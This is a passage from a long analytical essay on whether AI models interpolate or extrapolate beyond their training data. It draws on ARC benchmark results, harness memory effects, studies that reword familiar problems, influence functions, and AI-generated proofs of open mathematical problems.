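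The weaker position could become impossible to test. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab define "in-distribution" inputs in a footnote as those a model can reasonably respond to, whether or not it trained on anything like them. On that definition, saying that a system succeeds when each of its calls is in-distribution is almost a tautology. They offer some independent evidence. The code and commands the model wrote for long tasks closely resembled those it had written for short ones, and the smaller judgements they could check were about as accurate on the long tasks as in training. But as with dense sampling and factorisation, a fair test would specify in advance which steps count as familiar.

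The interpolation account also has to explain how a model chooses the steps. The problems in Liang and colleagues' study listed the operations in order, so the model never had to find them. Finding the right steps is often the hardest part of looking for a new proof, even when all the possible steps are familiar. If a model can find a way of dividing up a problem that is unlike any in its training, it is extrapolating in how it chooses steps, even if the steps themselves are familiar.

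The harness study comes closest to testing this. After training on short tasks, the models were tested on eight benchmarks that didn't directly share the structure of those tasks. The average score of the 27-billion-weight model rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. A version of it reached 58.5 after training on examples from invented tasks, but another model, Claude Opus 5.5, had designed those tasks around a method for solving each benchmark. The models could reuse a way of dividing up a problem on much longer inputs and on new subjects, but there is little evidence that they found new ways by themselves.

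## What do results on the ARC puzzles show?

Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test the ability to adapt to a problem unlike any seen in training, which he thought networks lacked. If he was right, people would find the puzzles easy and networks with fixed weights would fail them, however large they grew. That is roughly what happened for about five years. The best systems now solve nearly all of the puzzles, but it is debatable whether this refutes or confirms the prediction.

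### A worked puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzle below is simplified from an example in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The numbers stand for colours, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 3 for green and 4 for yellow.

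| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 3 3 0 0 | 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 0 0 | 3 3 3 0 0 |
| 3 3 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 3 0 0 | 0 0 3 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 0 | 0 3 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 1 4 | 0 0 0 1 4 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 4 | 0 0 0 1 4 | 0 0 0 4 1 |

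The green shape turns, while the small block in the corner stays the same. In example 1, the yellow cell is at the top right of the block and the shape makes a quarter turn clockwise. In example 2, the yellow cell is at the bottom right and the shape makes a half turn. Each step the yellow cell moves around the block seems to add a quarter turn. In the test, the yellow cell is at the bottom left, so the shape should make a three-quarter turn. The top three rows of the answer are 3 3 0 0 0, 3 0 0 0 0 and 3 0 0 0 0, and the bottom two rows don't change.

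Copying the change from whichever example is more similar would give the wrong answer. Looking up the rule wouldn't work either, because Case and Danger say in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles have the same rule. But the rules draw on a shared set of ideas that nearly everyone has, such as movement, counting and sameness. Vakde writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the original evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. ARC therefore mostly tests out-of-combination cases. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

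### From 0% to 98%

In the first public competition, in 2020, no deep learning entry scored above 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the official tests and an annual competition, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Chollet says later base models, which answer without first writing out long reasoning, scored about 10% after a roughly 50,000-fold increase in scale. Years earlier, methods that simply tried huge numbers of short programs had scored up to 50%.

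In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which writes out long reasoning, scored much higher than earlier models. It scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, which cost about $26 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, which cost about $4,560 a puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement.

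The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and the original became ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger explain that the new set left out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and that its puzzles usually combined two or more rules. Scores fell sharply on the new set. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights, solved about 45% of ARC-AGI-1 but only about 8% of ARC-AGI-2. The drop resembles the earlier results on chains of operations, where networks that could apply each rule often failed to combine them.

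ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the grid puzzles with small games. The table combines the older scores above, two scores for late 2025 from TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), and figures from ARC Prize's *Results*. Where a game score has two figures, the lower one comes from ARC Prize's standard set-up and the higher one from a set-up that keeps the model's reasoning between moves.

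| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | | |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7 to 87.5 | | |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | | 45 | |
| Late 2025 | Poetiq | | 54 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 62.7 or 99.9 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 70.3 or 100 |

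The annual competition is a stricter test, because entries must run offline on limited hardware and the final puzzles are hidden. The 2025 winner scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, even after training on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. On 4 December 2026 the foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Three other teams passed 85%.

### Writing, testing and revising rules

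Most leading systems propose a rule, check it against the examples and revise it, a process ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes two versions. In the original, a language model wrote hundreds of short Python programs for each puzzle. The system ran them on the example grids, ranked them by results and developed the best ones further.

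In the puzzle above, an early program might turn every green shape a quarter turn clockwise. It would get example 1 right and example 2 wrong, which shows that the size of the turn must depend on something. A revised program could use the position of the yellow cell to set the turn. Checking a program against the examples is exact and needs no similar puzzle in the training data, but the idea of looking at the yellow cell still has to come from the language model.

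For ARC-AGI-2, Berman replaced Python with plain English because the rules had become too awkward to write as code. Another model follows the English instructions on the example grids, so the system can still compare the results with the right answers.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system built on an open model with 176 billion weights. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently write and test programs, and then a "refiner" inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This version scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents use short bursts of actions to test guesses about a game, and they keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. This version scored 75.56% without training any weights on the test games.

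Other systems do change their weights for each puzzle. *ARCANA* (2026) describes a system with 48 million weights that trains further on the examples, which it also rotates and reflects to get more of them. It leaves the original table of weights, W, alone and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin tables, r is their narrow dimension (here 8) and α sets the size of the correction. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W would hold 262,144 weights, while A and B together would hold 8,192. With so few numbers to adjust, 50 training steps take little compute, and a handful of examples can't rewrite the whole network.

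The full system solved 35.8% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Without the training on each puzzle it solved 28.3%, and without the step that revises answers it solved 25.0%. Both kinds of adaptation helped, revision slightly more.

A control experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) suggests that this sort of training does teach the rule. Training a model with 7 billion weights on each puzzle's examples raised its accuracy, but the gain disappeared when the examples had wrong answers. Practice with the format alone should have helped in both cases. The test was small, with 40 held-out puzzles and a single training run.

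Scores also depend on how long a model reasons. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that reducing an open model's reasoning effort to medium cut its ARC-AGI-2 score from 28.1 to 5.9. But asking a model to revise its answers doesn't always help. When the researchers showed the model its first answers and gave it only a small budget to fix them, it changed eight right answers to wrong ones and corrected one.

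### Misreading the grids

A model may fail a puzzle because it misreads the grids, in which case the score says little about its reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that people find these puzzles far harder as rows of digits than as coloured squares. They suspected that ARC favours people partly because of human eyesight, and in December 2025 they reported an experiment that separates perception from reasoning:

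1. A model describes each image in words, without seeing the other images in the puzzle. The prompt asks it to attend to things people notice at once, such as objects, colours and shapes.
2. A model receives all the images and descriptions together and solves the puzzle.

Each description covers only one image, so it can't reveal the rule that connects the images. If the descriptions raise the model's score, the model must have had trouble recognizing what was in the images.

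The experiments used three sets of puzzles in the style of ARC, but not ARC itself. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler changes than ARC. Bongard-LOGO asks whether a drawing shares a concept with a group of other drawings, and ACRE asks which objects make a board light up. With written descriptions, GPT-4o's score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, went from 22% to 34.5% on ACRE. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for LLaVA, the score rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93% GPT-4o got by itself.

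Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning for samples of 50 or 100 puzzles and assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong.

| Puzzles and input | Errors | Perception | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, images only | 44 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, with descriptions | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, images only | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, with descriptions | 27 | 13 | 14 |
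| ACRE, images only | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, with LLaVA's descriptions | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, with GPT-4o's descriptions | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With images only, 103 of the 120 errors began with perception. That share overstates how much improving vision alone would help, because an error counts only as a perception error if the model misread the grid, even when it would also have missed the rule. With the descriptions, perception errors on Mini-ARC fell by 15, but reasoning errors rose by eight, and the model still failed about 80% of the puzzles.

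The two stages also partly overlap. Someone who describes a grid as "a green L-shape and a small block with one yellow cell" has already split it into the parts that the rule uses. This factorisation is a good part of the solution to the puzzle above.

The experiment used models that are now old, and many ARC systems read the grids as text. Adding pictures of the grids lowered the score of the open model in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* by 4.5 points. However, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on the ARC-AGI-3 games still depend on perception, not planning.

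This complicates ARC as a test of Chollet's argument, which treats perception as the easy part. He could reply that he would expect poor perception here, because flat coloured grids are very different from the photographs that models train on. But then a low score doesn't show whether perception or reasoning failed, as with Barrett and colleagues' picture puzzles.

### Remembering what happened

In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. The player has to find out by acting, and then use what it has learned in harder levels. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so taking more actions to win lowers the score. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48%.

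In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Part of the problem turned out to be the harness around the models, so the scores alone don't show that language models can't learn a new game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the problem to the official harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

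OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before.

With GPT-6 Astra the difference was even larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness, which by then let a model carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With reasoning preserved, it barely changed, from 98.4% to 98.6%. Much of the extra effort under the standard harness may have gone into repeating earlier reasoning.

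Other models show similar gaps. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with its reasoning preserved and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on the standard harness, with 81.2% compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The foundation reasonably uses this harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, but the results partly reflect how well a model writes notes to itself.

The weights and training data were the same under both harnesses, so the distance between the games and that data can't explain a gap of 30 or 40 points. The harness doesn't fully explain the low scores either, since GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 38.3% with both settings on. But the scores below 1% reflected the networks' memory as well as how badly they extrapolate.

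### Did networks learn to recombine?

Chollet thinks the results confirm his prediction that interpolation from fixed weights would fail on ARC. In his view, scores rose only when systems began to recombine what they knew at test time. His 2024 analysis of o3 for ARC Prize describes an ordinary language model as a store of small programs. The model can fetch and run these programs, but it can't build a new one when a problem requires it. He thought o3 had overcome this limit by searching through possible chains of thought for one that solves the puzzle, which he called "natural language program search".

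The flat scores of base models support him, as does the steep fall in scores when a model has less time to reason. But he acknowledged that he was speculating about how o3 worked. He also thought it a weakness that o3 couldn't run its English "programs" to check them. Berman's system gets round this by having another model carry them out.

The other reading is that networks trained by gradient descent learned to recombine, and the best evidence for it comes from ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI describes the official harness as generic and without tools, so no programmer had supplied a search procedure or a way to run code. GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Such exact rules come close to the program-centric abstraction that Chollet thought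 deep learning could barely produce.

Some designers still build that procedure in. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a Python simulation of the game, checks it against all its observations so far, simplifies it and uses it to plan. There, Chollet can fairly give some of the credit to the design. With GPT-6 Astra, it's harder to credit anything but the network, since the recombination happened in text that the network generated with fixed weights.

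Results from small networks raise a different problem for the claim in *Deep Learning with Python* that the inability to adapt is inherent to curve fitting. CompressARC fits a network to one puzzle at a time, with no earlier training or outside data, and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1, though only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and on the evaluation puzzles with their answers hidden, and reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 for 67 cents. Both systems fit curves by gradient descent rather than writing programs, but they do so after seeing the new puzzle. These results suggest that much of the inability to adapt comes from finishing the fitting beforehand.

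Case and Danger instead used no neural networks. Their system, AlexNot, looks for the program that gives the shortest description of the examples. It starts from many candidates, alters and recombines the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern-matchers for ideas such as movement and counting to decide what to try. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), in about 30 seconds of processor time each.

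AlexNot doesn't interpolate, so those 16 puzzles show that recombination is enough for some of ARC, at least when people have supplied the parts. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. NVARC had won with 24.03% on a different set of hidden puzzles, so the exact gain is uncertain. Still, the two systems seem to solve partly different puzzles.

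The gap between AlexNot's 13% and the best systems' roughly 90% is more informative. Both kinds of system propose rules and check them against the examples. AlexNot only recombines rules, so it should do well if recombining were the only hard part. It has trouble choosing among an enormous number of possible combinations, and a language model is much better at predicting which ones are worth trying. More processor time would presumably help AlexNot, though the number of combinations multiplies with every extra rule.

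Chollet expected something like this, since he has long recommended using a network's guesses to guide a search through programs. But the network then does a large share of the reasoning. In the worked puzzle, the main insight is that a yellow cell might control a rotation, and a network learned to make that step from data.

The prediction about networks that answer immediately with fixed weights has held up. ARC results give much less support to the broader claim that reasoning needs something other than a trained network, because trained networks now propose the rules and, in the games, also test and revise them.

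All three versions deliberately use ideas that nearly everyone already has, so a solver never needs a new concept. The foundation plans to change this with ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027. According to Faisal, the tasks will require new ideas as well as new uses of known ones.

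## Can anyone tell whether a large model is interpolating?

Researchers could list what lay outside the training data in the small experiments described earlier, but nobody can do this for a model trained on much of the web. A question that looks new may have been on a web page for years. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions in the published SciEval test, but only 26% when the questions were freshly generated.

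Even with a full list of the training data, we would have to choose what "between" means before we could tell whether a model is interpolating. A new three-page proof lies between the one-page and ten-page proofs in the training data if we compare them only by length. But if we compare thousands of features at once, almost every new proof lies outside the old ones, as almost every new photograph does. Someone who chooses the features after seeing the result can therefore call it either interpolation or extrapolation.

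### Rewording familiar problems

Researchers can avoid the first problem by changing a familiar question in a way that shouldn't matter. The best-known example is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. It uses 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics questions. Each problem becomes a template with blanks for the names and numbers, and models are tested on 50 rounds of new versions (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, *AbstRaL*, 2025).

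Scores fell by between one and nine percentage points in the original study. The smallest drops could be due to chance, since the score of a model that is right 90% of the time varies by about three points between random sets of 100 questions. Scores fell much further when Mirzadeh's group added an irrelevant detail. For example, a question might ask for the total when someone picks 12 pears and 5 apples, and mention that two of the apples are small. Their size doesn't affect the total, but models often subtracted the small apples in questions like this. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and by about 17 for o1-preview, an early model that wrote out long reasoning.

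The cause of these drops isn't obvious. Changing a number can make the arithmetic harder as well as less familiar. GSM-Plus, a similar test, for example, changes 16 to 1600. Gao and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion weights to replace the numbers with symbols, write the solution in symbols and pass it to an equation solver. This almost eliminated the drop from changed numbers and reduced the drop from irrelevant details. It may have worked because the models had learned to ignore the particular numbers, which is abstraction in the sense used earlier, or because they no longer had to do the arithmetic.

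The Alice riddle, from a 2024 study by Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues, needs only simple arithmetic. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also a sister. Most models at the time usually got it wrong, and the success rates of some better ones changed sharply when only the numbers changed. Small families and small numbers are common on the web, so a lack of similar text is unlikely to explain this failure. The models seem to have followed a common pattern in which the answer is a number given in the question.

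Other tests change the rules of familiar tasks. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models tasks such as adding in base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82 rather than 81. The column method is otherwise the same, so someone who understands carrying can adapt it. Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, report that the models did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the usual ones.

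They also describe a test in which models plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. GPT-4 solved 35.6% of the problems, compared with 78% for people. When the researchers replaced the familiar terms with unrelated words but kept the structure of the problems the same, GPT-4 solved none without an example and 2% with one. Later in 2024, the group behind this test found that o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the reworded ones. That is still a large gap, but it is hard to explain how the model solved about half of the reworded problems if it had only memorised descriptions of blocks.

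These results are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026. Even a perfect score from a current model would be hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues note that a common way to make models more robust is to train them on many reworded copies of the same problem, which puts the rewording test inside the training distribution. These tests are therefore better at detecting dependence on familiar wording than at showing that a model can extrapolate.

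### Tracing answers to training documents

Another approach is to ask which training documents an answer depends on. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues did this for two language models with 7 and 35 billion weights, using five million documents from the models' training data. They couldn't retrain the models without each document in turn, so they estimated its effect with a formula known as an influence function:

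influence of document z on answer a ≈ g(a) · H⁻¹ · g(z)

Here g(a) and g(z) are the slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, measured on the answer and on the document. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The result is positive if training on the document would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

The most influential documents often contained the answers to factual questions, but hardly ever the answers to questions that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. For the mathematical questions, they tended instead to show how to do that kind of calculation, in formulas, worked examples or code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers.

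This is evidence against the idea that models answer such questions by looking up similar ones. It fits the earlier finding that a training set can cover the steps of a problem without covering the problem itself. But the questions were easy and of familiar kinds, and the formula is only approximate. The result is also consistent with models interpolating between procedures. The study is most useful for making that idea testable, since researchers could count the documents that show a procedure and check whether the count predicts success.

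### The cycle double cover proof

Open problems in mathematics seem to offer a cleaner test, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. The conjecture says that in any graph without a bridge, we can choose loops so that every edge is in exactly two of them. For example, the four triangular faces of a tetrahedron are loops that cover each edge twice.

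OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is only three pages long, and its argument has four steps:

1. It is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point. This was already known.
2. By a theorem from the 1970s, we can label each edge with a string of three bits, other than 000, so that the labels at each point cancel out. For example, the labels 001, 010 and 011 cancel because each position contains an even number of 1s.
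3. Replace each label with a pair of strings that differ by that label, so that every string appears either twice or not at all at each point. The three labels above could become {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}.
4. For each of the eight possible strings, take all the edges whose pair contains it. These edges form separate loops, because either two of them or none meet at each point. Every edge has two strings in its pair, so it is covered exactly twice.

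Step 3 is hard because the two ends of an edge may need different pairs, even though suitable pairs are easy to find at any single point. The proof turns this into a set of linear equations. A graph with n points has 3n/2 edges, and each edge gives three equations, so there are 9n/2 equations in 9n/2 unknowns. Equal numbers don't guarantee a solution, because some changes to the unknowns have no effect on the equations. The proof shows that a solution could fail to exist only if a certain total were odd, but that total counts each edge involved twice, so it is always even.

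Mathematicians admired the proof but found little new in it. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* (The Decoder), Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester called it "short, elementary" and said someone could have found it in the 1980s. He traced its core ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper doesn't cite. He suspects a person would have tried the natural labelling, seen the equations fail and given up, whereas the model kept trying small variations until one worked. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Scientific American) also describes the proof as combining earlier methods and getting a little more out of them.

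OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* told the model to assume that a proof existed, to use up to 64 agents on different approaches, and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The model produced its proof in less than an hour. The prompt mentions "flow formulations", the family of methods that includes step 2, but only in a long list of general approaches. It allowed the model to search the web for standard theorems but not for a solution. The model may therefore have read the 1983 paper while working, and Bloom doubts that it came up with the strategy by itself.

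This is an out-of-combination case, because the parts were in the literature but nobody had combined them in a way that worked. The small variation that made the equations solvable was also new, though close to things people might have tried. The result goes beyond the experiments in which models carried out a list of operations they were given, because here the model had to find the steps. But it found them through a great deal of trial and error, and the result doesn't show that a single pass through the network can reach far beyond its training data.

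### Surprising results and familiar methods

Bloom expected only a small proportion of open problems to be of this kind, needing only existing theory and a lot of patience. OpenAI's October 2026 release gives some idea of the proportion. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI describes 63% of those as fully solved. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model mostly proved or disproved general statements by other means.

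One result was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called the weaker version an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined" proving without also proving the full hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. So a result can surprise experts even when its method mostly recombines existing ones.

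The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI released in November, is harder to assess. The conjecture is that in polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of flat-sided solids such as cubes, the number of edges needed to walk between any two corners grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. The AI's proof shows that in some polytopes the shortest walk is longer than any such power allows. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, the mathematician Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the conjecture.

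The model couldn't have taken this answer from expert opinion. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true, some expected it to be false, and most wouldn't have bet on either. The smallest polytope in the construction reportedly has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, so the model also couldn't have found the counterexample by trying small cases and needed a general argument. But Huiberts had not read the proof when she wrote this. She accepted it because Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had certified it.

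A Lean certificate shows that a proof is correct, but not where its ideas came from. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt, how much computing the work used or how much people steered it. In the October release, only ten results came with their prompts. The Hirsch disproof is therefore strong evidence of what the model can achieve, but weak evidence of how it found the disproof.

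Others see more originality in these results than Bloom saw in the cycle double cover proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 of the October papers, though he was writing within days of their release. Roman Sauer is more specific in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He found one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called both solutions "deeply creative".

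Sauer also repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse constantly. If that is true, recombination is a large part of human mathematics too, and finding familiar parts in an AI's proof doesn't show that the proof lacks something human proofs have. The choice of trick may be the original part. If every such choice counts as interpolation, so does much of Sauer's own work.

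### Howard's case and the replies

Jeremy Howard, who in 2018 introduced an early method of adapting pretrained language models to specific tasks, argues that models can't extrapolate. In the interview *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?* (Howard and Scarfe, 2026), he compares a model to a curve fitted to data, which goes off "in wild directions" beyond the points it covers. He accepts that models are good at combining things they have learned. He also says nobody yet knows the limits of interpolation, because there are so many ways to interpolate within such a large training set.

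Howard's best example is a compiler (a program that translates code into computer instructions) that Anthropic's Claude wrote in the programming language Rust without access to the code of existing compilers. Howard says that Claude's training data had included many copies of the code of LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers. LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, told him that Claude's compiler repeated a design choice that Lattner now considers a mistake and that nobody else had made. A shared mistake is good evidence of copying, but it shows only where that part of the design came from.

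Howard also describes models that are brilliant one moment and "worse than stupid" the next, which he takes as a sign that they have left their training data. A reply in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, an online discussion of the interview, objects that this account explains nothing unless it can predict the failures. If "inside the training distribution" includes everything anyone could make by recombining existing texts, it is hard to say what would be outside it.

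The same reply offers a rival explanation, that models often fail because they don't have enough information about the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC games nearly tripled when OpenAI let it retain more of what it had already worked out, which supports this explanation.

Another reply in the same discussion is that people are also bad at going beyond what they know. On this view, a hard problem typically needs three to five ideas, and several groups often solve it at about the same time because the last missing idea has just become available. The difference between people and models would then be one of degree. A fair objection is that humanity invented mathematics and science without any outside source of training data. But that took billions of people thousands of years, so it isn't an obvious standard for one model working for a few hours.

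In February 2026, before the proofs described above, Howard said that, based on what mathematicians had told him, models were solving open problems by combining closely related results. Bloom's account of the cycle double cover proof fits that well. Sauer's account fits it less well, because the two problems were so different.

### Extrapolation under another name

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe much the same abilities as Howard but call them extrapolation. They reject the view that language models merely repeat likely text. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model can answer 12, although 11 must be far more common after "8 + 3". It has inferred from the two examples that it should add one to each sum. They argue that the prompt selects relevant knowledge from training and the model extends it to the new case, which they call context-directed extrapolation.

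They also reject the idea that models can reason as people do at their best. Using a scale from educational research, they argue that models can understand material, for example by classifying new items with a rule they have been given, but can't apply it without being given the rule. A linguist applies knowledge in this way when working out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language. They propose that showing a model can do this requires ruling out both memory and context-directed extrapolation as likely explanations for its success.

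The cycle double cover proof meets the first condition fairly well, since there was no proof to remember. The second is harder to meet, because a defender could call any success an extension of earlier knowledge. Their description of applying knowledge includes solving an unseen problem with things learned before, which seems to fit the proof. If the proof doesn't count, they would need to say what it lacks. Their position is more specific than Howard's in one respect, because it predicts failure at a recognisable kind of task, which researchers could check by testing a model on an invented language.

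Howard says that models interpolate and can't extrapolate. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues say that models extrapolate from their training data, yet they and Howard largely agree about what models do. This supports a third view, that the distinction has no clear meaning for large models. Any realistic task is familiar in some ways and unfamiliar in others, so critics doubt that anyone can tell whether a failure came from poor interpolation or poor extrapolation. The failure could also come from too few layers in the network or too few examples.

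That view is right about most uses of the words, but it goes too far if it means that no one could draw a distinction. The study that trained CLIP without sketches and paintings drew one for images, and researchers could do something similar with text. They could, for example, train a large model only on mathematics published before a certain year and ask it to prove results that later required a new technique. This would be expensive, and they would have to check the training data carefully for later material, but the boundary would be fixed before the test. If the model reinvented the technique, the claim that models can't go beyond their training data would be false in a clearly stated sense.

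OpenAI's 4,000 problems would allow an easier test if the company published the full list, including the failures. Someone who believes that models interpolate could rank the problems by how close they are to existing results, using a measure chosen without knowing which ones the model solved. Of the 4,000 problems, 372 (about 9%) led to published results. If the rate were no higher among the closest 400, closeness to the literature would not explain the model's success. If the closest 400 included most of the 372, the interpolation account would have correctly predicted where the model succeeds. The ranking would also have to predict success better than simpler measures, such as how many people had worked on each problem.

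## What else could explain why reasoning lagged behind perception?

Reasoning may have lagged behind perception for reasons that have little to do with how far new cases lie from the training cases. A network may not have enough steps to finish a calculation, training may fail to find the right weights, small errors may add up, the training data may omit intermediate steps, or reasoning tests may be harsher than perception tests. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and some predict the same failures as the interpolation account. The most informative experiments are those in which a network fails even though the training data cover the task well, or in which performance changes while coverage stays the same.

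### Too few steps in a row

A transformer processes its whole input in a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many things at once, but if every step needs the result of the one before, the number of layers limits how many steps fit into one pass. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, many squares can be filled in independently, so extra people would speed up the work. They wouldn't help with a hard puzzle, because each square depends on others.

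In complexity theory, TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of any length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority (whether most of their inputs are 1), and their number can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve any problem outside this class. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results support the same conclusion.

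Theorists believe that deciding whether a map of one-way streets has a route from one place to another is a problem outside TC⁰. They haven't proved it, because nobody has shown that the classes thought to be larger than TC⁰ actually are. If they are right, more data can't solve the problem, since no setting of the weights would work for maps of every size.

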